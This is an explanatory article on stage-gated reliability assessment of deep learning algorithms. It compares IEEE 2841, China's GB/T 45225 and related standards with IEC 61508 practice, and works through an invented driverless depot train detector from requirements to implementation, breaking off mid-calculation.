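# Stage-gated reliability assessment of deep learning algorithms, from requirements to operation

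## What reliability means for a deep learning system, and what a stage gate is

In a stage-gated reliability assessment, assessors examine a deep learning project at the end of each stage, from requirements through design and implementation to operation. They let it continue only if measured properties of the algorithm, its data, its code and its environment reach values set beforehand. Two standards, IEEE 2841-2022 and China's GB/T 45225-2025, describe such an assessment.

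The method matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in driving, medicine or aviation. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the 126 cases then listed in a public database of AI incidents and linked 72 of them to reliability, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. The database collects news stories, so the figures show that such failures happen but give little indication of how often.

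Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A deep learning algorithm is the code and network structure that learn a function from data. Training the algorithm produces a deep learning model, which then runs in a system such as a car or a scanner.

### Reliability, accuracy, safety and robustness

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines *reliability* (2015) as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. A companion entry, *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability of doing so. The interval can be measured in units other than clock time. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for a self-driving car and calls to the algorithm for AI software. A failure is any occasion on which the system does not deliver the required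 service under the stated conditions, so a reliability figure can be interpreted only once someone has written down the requirement and the conditions.

Accuracy is narrower than reliability. It is the share of outputs that are correct on a set of test examples. In an invented example, the makers of a shuttle bus test its pedestrian detector on images of 10,000 people, 100 of whom use wheelchairs. The detector finds all 9,900 people on foot and misses everyone in a wheelchair. Its accuracy is 99%, but it would not detect a wheelchair user crossing in front of the bus.

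Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, as defined in IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that this makes safety depend on how much risk a society tolerates. German roads, which had more than 5,000 deaths a year when he wrote, would count as safe because people keep driving on them.

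A reliable system can be unsafe, and an unreliable one may still do no harm. Suppose a bus's detector is required to detect people within 30 metres and never misses one at that range. The detector is perfectly reliable, but the bus is still unsafe if it needs 40 metres to stop. If the detector instead keeps reporting pedestrians who are not there, and halts a slow bus on a fenced track every few minutes, it is unreliable but hurts nobody.

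Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct when something disturbs the inputs, by chance or on purpose. The detector may find a man in a clear image but miss him when rain streaks the lens or when he wears a coat with a pattern designed to fool it. Distribution shift occurs when the images the system receives in use differ as a group from those engineers used to build or test the model, even though no single image has anything wrong with it. For example, a detector trained on summer streets may have to find people in hooded winter coats. Hong and colleagues attribute many prediction errors to distribution shift. The US standards institute NIST treats accuracy and robustness as contributors to a trustworthy system, and reliability as the goal of correct operation overall, under expected conditions of use and over a given period.

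### Failure on demand and the operational profile

How often the detector fails depends on whom the bus meets. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in actual use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits the idea to Musa's work of 1993 on conventional software and applies it to deep learning classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. With a profile in hand, an assessor can define the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one use drawn at random from that profile:

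pfd = Σ OP(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. OP(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not.

If one person in 100 on the shuttle's route uses a wheelchair, the pfd is 0.01, which matches the test result. The same model has a pfd of 0.1 on hospital grounds, where the share might be one in ten, and 0.001 on a route where only one person in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes more generally that reliability depends on how people use the software as well as on the software itself.

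Machine learning researchers call nearly the same quantity the generalisation error, which is a model's error rate across all inputs, not just its training data. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the two are equal for a classifier if each error is weighted by the operational profile. The error rate on a test set is therefore a fair estimate of the pfd when the test set resembles actual use, but otherwise it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

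A pfd describes only the next use, and the risk builds up over many uses. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − pfd)ⁿ. At a pfd of 0.001, the bus has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 people without missing one.

### How engineers make a deep learning model

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Engineers first collect examples and label each one with the correct answer. Where real examples are scarce or dangerous to gather, they add artificial ones.

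They then choose a network structure, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by numerical weights, often millions of them. An objective function (also known as a loss function) expresses the gap between the network's outputs and the labels as a single number. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make that number smaller. The number is usually an average over all the examples, which is one way the wheelchair problem can arise. Because 100 people contribute little to an average that includes 9,900 others, the average can fall to a low value while the model still misses the whole group.

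Next, engineers test the model on examples kept out of training. If the results are good enough, they build the model into the larger system, monitor it in operation and update it when necessary. Ashmore and colleagues add decisions about when to return to an earlier step. Engineers return to the data if the trained model performs poorly, and to either the data or the training if its error on the test examples exceeds the limit set in the requirements.

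### Why its faults are systematic

A valve fails at random through corrosion or wear, and two identical valves rarely break in the same hour. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specifying, designing or building a system, and they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them do. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists software faults and errors in the requirements specification among the causes of systematic failures.

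A deep learning model with frozen weights belongs with the software. Given the same image it produces the same output, and if it missed the wheelchair once it will miss it every time. A spare does not help either. Two valves in series protect a pipeline when one of them sticks open, but two copies of one model miss the same person. (Chatbots and other models that choose their outputs partly by chance are an exception, since the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one.)

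Zhao gives two reasons for describing failure in terms of probability, even though an input that triggers a failure will always do so. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure, and nobody knows which inputs the system will receive next. Reliability depends on how often use activates a fault. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced about once every 5,000 years of operation on average. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

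A reviewer looking for systematic faults in conventional software can check the code against a written specification. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) argue in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* that deep learning has only training examples, with no document linking inputs to outputs. They say that "data is the new specification" and that a bug no longer has a simple definition. This slightly overstates the problem, because the bus maker can and should write down that the detector must find wheelchair users at 40 metres. But nobody can write down how a wheelchair looks, pixel by pixel, in every light and from every angle, which is the reason for using a learning algorithm. The requirement therefore specifies what the system must do, but not the mapping from inputs to outputs that the algorithm has to learn.

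### The stage gate and its precedents

A stage gate is a decision point at the end of a project stage, with stated inputs, criteria and outcomes. The inputs might include a test report and an audit of the labels. Each criterion pairs an index (a measured or checked property, such as the miss rate) with a threshold it must meet. The possible outcomes are that the work goes on, the team repeats the stage, or the project stops. If the shuttle's only criterion were a miss rate of 1% or less over all pedestrians, the detector would pass. If the requirement covers wheelchair users, that would be a false pass, which is a decision to let through an algorithm that does not meet the requirement.

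The term "stage gate" comes from product development. In the 1980s the management scholar Robert Cooper described a process in which managers review a new product between stages and decide whether to keep funding it, put it on hold, send it back or cancel it. The purpose was to stop spending money on weak products.

Safety engineers arrived at a similar structure. IEC 61508, first issued in the late 1990s, lays out a lifecycle of 16 steps from first concept to decommissioning. Hazard analysis is the third step, before anyone designs the system in detail. Ladkin explains that the sequence is fixed so that an auditor can check whether the developers carried out every necessary activity.

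IEC 61508 also grades the work. Each safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure rises, receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 on the basis of a risk analysis. The Norwegian reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give the target figures for random hardware failures, with typical uses:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Typical use |
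|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Isolation of oil wells |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Railway signalling |

An integrity level sets rules about how people work as well as failure figures. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the figures mainly cover hardware, while a system can also fail through a wrong specification, a programming error or a maintenance mistake. Component data sheets don't give the rate of such failures. The rules therefore cover matters such as which specification methods, programming languages and tests developers use, and they become stricter as the level rises. Careful work is expensive, and scaling it to the severity of failure directs the money to where a mistake would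 do most harm. In stage-gated deep learning projects, the reliability objective, a level of rigour that the team sets at the start, serves the same purpose.

Aviation grades its software in a similar way. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers work to a design assurance level, the most demanding of which is A. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each test back to a requirement.

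### What a learned component breaks

Hazard analysis still works for deep learning systems. A bus maker can still work out what happens when the detector misses someone, and how bad it would be. But the chain from requirement to code to test breaks down, for reasons that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe from inside the aircraft industry in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The model's detailed behaviour emerges from training, so no written requirement specifies it. People can't interpret the weights, so they can't trace requirements to them. Structural coverage, the usual measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, no longer distinguishes good testing from bad, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

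Regulators and standards bodies have responded mostly by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration began with a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, a level D function. The draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, applies only up to level C and only to models that no longer learn once in service.

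The rules are not yet final. EASA proposed general AI rules in November 2025 but had still not replied to public comments on them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft text posted by BSI, the British standards body, covers one class of AI software directly and another only with extra requirements from a separate document.

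Developers of learned components therefore need another basis for passing a project through a gate, and there are three main proposals. The first, gating on indices, passes a stage when the measured properties of the algorithm, data, code and environment meet their thresholds. The second, a safety case, requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The third is statistical testing, and its advocates argue that only trials drawn from the operational profile can show how often the system will fail.

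## The case for gating on measured indices: IEEE 2841 and the Chinese standards

Supporters of gating on indices argue that a fault costs least to correct in the stage where it arises, and that shared measurements let a buyer compare projects. IEEE (2023), the engineering association that published IEEE 2841-2022, says the standard's purpose is "shortening the development cycle" of deep learning algorithms and improving the quality of the software that uses them.

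The claim about cost rests on the order of the work. Suppose annotators working for the shuttle maker label 2,000 people in wheelchairs as "other object". An assessor who samples the labels before training will find the mistake, and the annotators can correct it in a few days. If nobody checks the labels until the trained model misses wheelchair users in a test, the engineers first have to find the cause, which could just as well be the network structure or the objective function. They then have to relabel the data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. If the fault only appears on the road, the company also has to take its buses out of service, and someone may already be hurt.

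This works for faults that are visible early, such as wrong labels, missing groups of people or coding errors, but not for behaviour that appears only with training, such as confusing wheelchairs with prams. IEEE's summary presents the shorter development cycle as an aim and cites no project that achieved it.

Two suppliers may each claim that their detector finds 95% of pedestrians, but the claims are comparable only if both suppliers used the same rule for how well the detector's box must fit each person. The China Electrotechnical Society's *Evaluation method of power vision detection algorithm*, an undated draft standard for models that inspect images of power equipment, counts a detection as correct if the label is right and the overlap with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A supplier who accepted an overlap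 of 0.3 could report a better figure from the same outputs.

The sponsors of these indices also have a commercial motive. The China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) recommends testing, evaluation and product certification as ways to turn Chinese standards into de facto industry standards. The institute, a think tank under China's industry ministry, calls such standards the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition. The sponsors therefore want wide adoption as well as safe products, though this does not make the indices worse.

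### How the texts are related

The oldest text dates from 2018. The China Electronics Standardization Institute lists T/CESA 1026-2018, a specification for evaluating deep learning algorithms, among the standards issued by 2021. The prefix "T/" marks a group standard, which is issued by an association rather than the government. The power-equipment draft cites AIOSS-01-2018, whose Chinese title has the same English translation. The matching year and title suggest that the two are the same text, but neither source connects them.

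IEEE authorised its own project in September 2019 and approved the standard on 21 September 2022. The standard is numbered 2841-2022 for the year of approval, although IEEE published it on 10 April 2023. IEEE's public record lists no Chinese forerunner, but the two sides were certainly in contact. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a Chinese national working group set up in August 2020. The group's tasks include an IEEE project on distributed training, but not IEEE 2841.

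The evidence linking the 2018 specification to the national standard is better. SESEC lists T/CESA 1026-2018 among the group's achievements and a "Specification for the assessment of deep learning algorithms" among its unfinished work. The State Administration for Market Regulation published *GB/T 45225-2025* on 24 January 2025, and it took effect the same day. Its main drafters include Mei Jingqing, a deputy leader of the working group, and Ma Chenghao, its secretariat contact. The national standard very probably came out of that unfinished project. However, its foreword lists no predecessor, so the indices and levels in the 2018 specification may not carry over unchanged.

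### What the two main standards contain

According to its summary (IEEE, 2023), IEEE 2841 covers an assessment index system, an assessment process, and assessment at the stages of demand (meaning requirements), design, implementation and operation. A separate standard, IEEE 3378-2025, covers large-scale models (IEEE, 2025).

GB/T 45225-2025 has a similar core. Its contents list gives about five pages to the index system, one to assessment levels and nine to the evaluation process. Three annexes follow:

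- Annex A covers the selection of indices and the setting of thresholds.
- Annex B gives a method for calculating the weights of indices.
- Annex C describes a case in which someone carried out the evaluation.

All three annexes are informative, which in standards drafting means that they offer guidance but impose no requirements. This matters most for the thresholds, because two companies can follow the same standard and set different pass marks. A buyer comparing the two companies needs their pass marks as well as their results.

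The public descriptions of both standards give only this structure and do not name the individual indices. The Chinese standard's opening definitions give some idea of its range. They include adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the algorithm is very likely to give a wrong answer, or a specific wrong answer the attacker has chosen. The scope covers both the algorithm and the trained model.

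The State Administration for Market Regulation lists three essential references in GB/T 45225, covering AI terminology, the security of personal information and the protection of biometric information. None is a functional safety standard. The assessment level in GB/T 45225 is the natural place for a reliability objective like the integrity levels of IEC 61508, but a team that builds a safety-critical system needs to supply its own hazard analysis because the references do not cover it.

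### What the indices measure

*Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a related group standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, gives a detailed example of such an index system. The standard took effect in September 2025 and sorts its indices into three groups, for operation, data and models.

| Group | Index | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
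| Operation | Mean time between failures | Running time, without planned stops, divided by the number of failures |
| Operation | Cost of downtime | Hours out of service times the loss per hour |
| Operation | Probability of failure on demand | Failed requests divided by all requests |
| Data | Coverage | Share of possible combinations of conditions with at least one data point |
| Data | Representativeness | Distance between the distribution of the sample and the target distribution |
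| Data | Accuracy | Variance of the data around their mean |
| Data | Traceability | Share of the data that engineers can trace from source to use |
| Data | Independence | A separate measure of its own |
| Model | Reliability, performance, generalisation and robustness | Several measures for each |

The formulas for operation, coverage and representativeness come without pass marks, so the user has to set them. This is hard for coverage, for example, because a high score can still leave serious gaps in the data. Suppose the shuttle maker divides the conditions on its route into four distances, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and two groups of people, on foot and in wheelchairs, which makes 72 combinations. If the data include at least one image for 60 of them, coverage is 83%, but the 12 empty combinations could be exactly those with a wheelchair user at night. A combination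 also counts as covered if it has a single image, which is too few to train or test a detector.

For representativeness the standard offers several measures of distance, and they behave differently. Take the shuttle's 10,000 images, 100 of them of wheelchair users, and a hospital route where one person in ten uses a wheelchair. The chi-squared statistic adds up, for each group, the squared difference between the observed and expected numbers, divided by the expected number:

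χ² = (100 − 1,000)² / 1,000 + (9,900 − 9,000)² / 9,000 = 810 + 90 = 900

With only 100 images in the same proportions, the result is 9, a hundred times smaller for the same imbalance. Under a fixed threshold of 50, the large data set would fail and the small one would pass. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the standard also lists, depends only on the proportions and is about 0.14 in both cases. An assessor who sets a chi-squared threshold has to state the sample size with it.

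The accuracy index has a different weakness. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control presents it as a measure of how closely the data agree with the true values, but the formula measures how far the data spread around their own average. If a rangefinder reads five metres short every time, every distance in the data set is wrong, but the variance does not change. A gate that relied on this index would let the error through. To catch it, engineers would have to compare a sample of the readings with independently measured distances.

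The standard's probability of failure on demand is an estimate of the pfd only if the recorded requests follow the operational profile.

The same document also contains non-numerical requirements. Developers must record model versions, training data versions and settings, and must keep at least one stable version ready in case a new one fails. For critical tasks they must combine models with different structures, for example a convolutional network and a transformer, and state how the system resolves disagreements between them. This partly addresses the problem of identical copies all missing the same person, though two different networks can still miss the same people if they learn from the same images.

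### How thresholds turn into grades

The power-equipment draft goes further than the other texts in public view, because it attaches numbers to grades and grades to decisions. For a model that classifies objects, it uses accuracy and three other indices. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall. Scene accuracy is the share of images in which the model detects the target. The draft sets these pass marks for large objects:

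| Grade | Visible-light images | Infrared or ultraviolet images | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every index | 80% on every index | Use it as it is |
| B | 85% | 75% | Use it after small changes |
| C | 80% | 70% | Improve parts of it, then decide |
| D | 70% | 60% | Change it substantially and test it again |
| E | 60% | 50% | Build a new model |

A model must generally meet the threshold on every index to earn the grade. The strength of this method is that a manager under pressure to release the product finds it harder to argue with a recall of 68% than with a colleague's doubts, and the table sets out in advance what a failure means.

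The draft then weakens this rule by letting assessors adjust the grade according to circumstances if one or two indices fall short. One example is a classifier for ultraviolet images with a scene accuracy of 82%, an accuracy of 78%, a precision of 77% and a recall of 64%. Its recall would give it a D under the strict rule, but the China Electrotechnical Society gives it a B−. That grade is in the band for models that need only small changes, although this model misses more than a third of the objects it should find.

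The marks also depend more on what models can achieve than on what the task needs. They are 10 percentage points lower for infrared and ultraviolet images in most grades, and lower again by 5% for medium-sized objects and 10% for small ones. The best existing model for each type of scene determines what counts as acceptable. In the draft's example, detecting smoke near power lines, a new model passes with a D if the best one available reaches only a C, although under the general table D models go back for substantial changes.

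A power company may have good reasons for this. If inspectors now look at every image themselves, a mediocre detector that flags some of the smoke can still help them. But safety engineers set targets the opposite way. They start from the harm a failure would cause and work out how rare that failure must be, whether or not anyone can build such a system yet. If nobody can, the project stops. For the driverless shuttle, a threshold that falls whenever the problem is difficult would be lowest for people who are small, far away or out after dark.

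GB/T 45225 adds weights, which express how much each index counts. Experts often derive weights by comparing indices in pairs. If they judge recall to be three times as important as speed, and there are no other indices, recall gets a weight of 0.75 and speed 0.25. An assessor can multiply each score by its weight and add the results. A project that scores 98 on recall, 95 on label quality and 50 on robustness, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gets a total of 87.5. With a pass mark of 85, it would pass despite its low robustness score. Weights help a buyer rank acceptable products, but a safety criterion that uses them also needs a minimum score for each index.

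### How an assessment proceeds

More than 30 organisations drafted GB/T 45225, including test laboratories, universities, SenseTime, Hikvision, Alibaba Cloud and the railway signalling company CASCO. The companies' knowledge of the technology is useful, but they are also likely to sell products that will be assessed against the standard. The standard is meant for developers as well as users and third parties, so a developer evaluating its own algorithm could choose the indices, set the thresholds and report the outcome.

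The power-equipment draft reduces this problem by asking the developer to submit the complete code, the configuration files and instructions for training and running the model before testing starts. An assessor who doubts a figure can then run the model again. The developer also submits the results of a tenfold cross-validation, in which engineers split the data into ten parts and train the model ten times, each time testing on the part they left out.

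The assessors then identify the task and the kind of scene, choose the indices and select a test set that shares no images with the training set. They run the tests, summarise the results and assign a grade. They also add noise to the images, shift them and change their brightness to see how much the results vary. The draft sets no pass mark for this check. It advises users to consider stability and speed, but the grade depends only on the indices in the table.

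The draft recommends test data with equal numbers of images in each class, which affects what a grade means. The shuttle's detector would have scored 50% instead of 99% on a test with 5,000 people on foot and 5,000 in wheelchairs, making the fault obvious. Balanced data help to find weak classes, but they are bad for estimating a pfd because they do not follow the operational profile.

The rule for averaging test results is harder to defend. The assessors divide the test set into ten parts, remove abnormal values and average the rest, so that errors don't distort the result. Suppose nine parts give 91% and one part, which holds most of the night images, gives 55%. The average of all ten is 87.4%, a B, but removing the low value raises it to 91%, an A. The abnormal value may be a measurement error, but it may also be the most important result of the test, so an assessor should find the cause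 before leaving it out.

### Whether a project must pass before it continues

IEEE's summary describes assessment at four stages but contains no rule that a project must pass one stage before it starts the next. The contents list of GB/T 45225 has no heading for such a rule either. The power-equipment draft makes its grade a condition for putting a finished model into use, which amounts to a single gate at the end. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control divides a system's life into seven phases from concept to retirement, including one for reassessment after operation begins.

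The standards therefore provide the measurements, but whoever adopts them most likely has to set the stop rule. The shuttle maker could write into its project plan that training may not begin until an audit finds fewer than one wrong label in 200. A city that buys the buses could put the same condition in the contract. Without such a rule, the project manager is free to ignore a design-stage assessment, and the argument that early correction is cheap becomes much weaker.

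Adopting either standard is voluntary. IEEE 2841 is a "recommended practice", IEEE's term for a document that describes the procedures it prefers, while documents with mandatory requirements are called "standards". The T in GB/T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", and Chinese law encourages companies to follow recommended national standards but obliges them to follow only mandatory ones. A recommended standard can still become binding in practice if a contract or a regulation requires it, or if a company publicly declares that its product conforms.

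Chinese standards distinguish between what a user must do and what a user should do. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control says that training data must include samples with noise, anomalies and environmental interference, and that developers must record the proportions. It only recommends setting a minimum proportion of extreme and abnormal samples, so a developer could conform with a handful of rainy images among 100,000.

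### Japan's graded qualities

The machine learning quality guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) grades internal qualities by level. These are properties of the data, the model and the development work that engineers can influence directly. In the worked case in the second edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 2 版*, the team first draws lessons from a proof of concept and adjusts its quality standards. It then evaluates the internal qualities, starting with whether the requirements analysis was sufficient.

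Ratios like recall don't measure that first quality. An assessor has to look at the shuttle maker's list of situations and judge whether anything important is missing, such as a wheelchair user at night in the rain. A miss rate would reveal the omission only if someone had already thought to include such people in the test. Grading by level therefore covers a kind of fault that measured indices can easily miss. However, two competent assessors may disagree about whether an analysis is sufficient, while they would get the same recall from the same model and the same images.

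## The four gates applied to one example

This example is invented, including all figures for the depot. A railway operator wants to run a driverless train inside a maintenance depot, where it carries no passengers and moves at up to 10 km/h. A camera at the front feeds a deep learning model, which signals the brakes when a person is on the track. The four stages come from IEEE 2841, *Recommended Practice for Framework and Process for Deep Learning Evaluation* (2022), and most of the measurement methods come from published assessments.

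The most detailed of these covers SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, data and test results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

### Requirements: how rare a miss must be

The first gate takes in a description of the depot and its traffic, a hazard analysis and a list of requirements for the detector.

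The hazard analysis compares missing a person with braking for a false alarm. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a miss as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking as severe and very hard to control, because the driver can do nothing about it. In the depot, by contrast, nobody on board can correct a miss, while a needless stop at 10 km/h with no passengers mostly causes delay.

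AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) assigns a car's object detector to ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. The level depends on how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can prevent harm. AIST bases its performance measures on only the first two. The depot operator cannot leave out the third, because the absence of a driver is what makes a miss so dangerous.

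Next, the team defines an encounter and a miss. An encounter begins when a person on or beside the track comes within 40 metres of the moving train. The detector misses that person if it has not reported them by the time the train is 15 metres away. At 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s, a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² on wet rails needs 2.78² / (2 × 0.5) = 7.7 metres to stop. It travels another 4.2 metres if the computer takes one second to respond and the brakes take half a second. The 15-metre limit therefore leaves about three metres to spare.

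The target is at most 1 missed person in 10,000 encounters. The depot has 20,000 encounters a year, and the hazard analysis assumes that after 199 misses out of 200 the person hears the train's bell and steps aside. The expected number of collisions is then:

20,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/200 = 0.01 a year

The operator accepts this rate of one collision in 100 years. The rate depends on the bell as much as on the detector. If workers wear ear protection and one in 20 fails to step aside, the same detector leads to a collision every ten years.

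Published targets for trains are much looser. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for detecting obstacles. In the depot, that would mean 200 misses and one collision a year. The target may be reasonable on a main line, where a train often cannot stop in time even if the driver sees the obstacle. Thomas and Conrad cite research by Lahneche and colleagues in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility.

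European law also makes a human driver a possible yardstick, since it allows a simplified safety approval if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. Few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles had been published. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) added 711 from controlled experiments, recording reaction times and distances to the obstacle. The depot operator could use such data as a minimum standard if the measurements covered slow trains at night.

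The requirements also list the operating conditions. SMIRK's were deliberately limited to clear daylight, clean sensors and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. The depot detector has to work at night, in rain and under floodlights, and find workers who crouch beside the wheels.

To check whether such a list is complete, Borg and colleagues used a formal inspection in which reviewers first read the document alone and then compared their findings. The inspection added two requirements, that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. They also used capture–recapture to estimate from the separate findings how much work remained. Suppose one depot reviewer finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with eight in common. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's problems, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which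 makes 15. Together they found 14, leaving about one. The estimate only works if the reviewers work independently and the problems are about equally easy to find, and it cannot count hazards that no reviewer would think of.

| Index | How the team measures it | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards with a numerical target | Check of the hazard analysis | All | 2 of 2 |
| Operating conditions missing from the list | Comparison with two weeks of depot video | None | None |
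| Problems still undiscovered | Capture–recapture from two reviews | 2 or fewer | About 1 |

The project passes. One of the 14 problems was that the draft, like SMIRK's requirements, covered only people standing upright. The reviewers corrected this before the gate. Otherwise the design team would have planned no images of crouching workers, and tests based on the same requirements would have omitted them too.

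### Design: the network, the cost of errors and the data plan

The second gate takes in the approved requirements, a comparison of candidate networks, the objective function and the data plan.

AIST shortlisted nine network designs for its object detector. Borg and colleagues chose the small version of YOLOv5, which has about 7.5 million adjustable parameters, for its balance of speed and accuracy. YOLOv5 locates and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. The depot team trains three candidates on a small pilot set and times them on the computer that will be installed in the train. If the team timed them only on an office workstation, it might discover after months of work that the best network was too slow for the train.

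The team also has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose the operator judges a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the model gives a probability p that someone is on the track. The expected loss is 99p from staying silent and 1 − p from raising an alarm, so an alarm has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 0.01.

Engineers can build the same preference into the objective function. Cross-entropy, a common choice for yes-or-no decisions, adds a penalty of −log(p) when a person is there and −log(1 − p) when nobody is. Multiplying the first penalty by 99 makes the model give higher scores, so the right alarm level rises from 0.01 to 0.5. An engineer who adds this weight but keeps the alarm level at 0.01 counts the preference twice, and the train will stop too often when nobody is there.

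These calculations assume that the scores are accurate probabilities, but neural networks' scores often are not. The final alarm level therefore has to come from validation data, examples kept out of training and used to choose settings. Borg and colleagues used 27,843 validation images and set SMIRK's level at 0.448, which kept false positives to 0.1% per image. Limiting false alarms first makes sense for a car on a country road, but for the depot train, the team chooses a level that keeps misses low and then checks whether the number of needless stops is tolerable. Borg and colleagues found that the measure used to select a model involves such trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. At the depot, the operator signs off on the ratio of 99 to 1 before training begins.

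The data plan links each requirement to the images needed for training and testing. Borg and colleagues set out these links in a table, covering distances from 10 to 100 metres, speeds from standing to running, and a range of angles. They then simulated 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in all.

The depot team plans to stage 10,000 encounters with volunteers and take five images from each, 50,000 in total. Its 5,000 test encounters come from three months of ordinary work at all hours, recorded by cameras on trains that still have drivers. No staged encounter goes into the test set.

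| Index | How the team measures it | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | One-hour run on the train's computer | 100 ms or less | 60 ms |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Signed decision by the operator | Agreed before training | 99 to 1 |
| Requirements with matching data | Check of the data plan | All | 14 of 14 |
| Encounters in both training and test plans | Comparison of recording schedules | None | None |

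The project passes again despite a flaw in the data plan, which lists night as a condition and names a source of night images but doesn't say how many the team needs. The index measures only whether matching data exist, so the assessor has no reason to object.

### Implementation: a failed first attempt

The third gate takes in the code, the labelled data, the training records and the trained model. The assessors check the code and data first and leave the 5,000 test encounters until last, because repeated attempts on the same test make a pass less meaningful.

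*Quality elements and testing methods of machine learning model and system* (2019), from the industry body China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), offers methods for much of this work. Its code checks include whether training settles on a stable result and whether any calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store. The depot's code passes both checks.

CESA also gives an example assessment of software that tracks moving objects, with a pass mark of 50% for tracking accuracy. Researchers usually define this measure as one minus the ratio of errors (misses, false detections and confused identities) to real objects. A tracker could therefore miss 49 people in 100 and still pass if it made no other errors. CESA's methods are useful for the depot, but its pass marks are not strict enough for a safety function.

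Borg and colleagues required each labelled box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. SMIRK's labels came from a simulator, where every pedestrian's position is known. At the depot, people draw the boxes by hand, so two annotators recheck 2,000 images. They find six with a missing or badly placed box, an error rate of 0.3%, which is below the 0.5% limit.

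The data then fail the check for balance. Only 1,500 of the 50,000 images (3%) show the depot in the dark, although 40% of real encounters happen at night. The volunteers had worked mostly day shifts. AIST found a similar imbalance in BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, in which daytime and clear weather are common but tunnels are rare.

CESA's population stability index gives the imbalance a number:

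PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the groups in the data. For each group, p is its share of the data under examination and q its share of the reference data. With real encounters as the reference, the depot's result is:

(0.03 − 0.40) × ln(0.03 / 0.40) + (0.97 − 0.60) × ln(0.97 / 0.60) = 0.96 + 0.18 = 1.14

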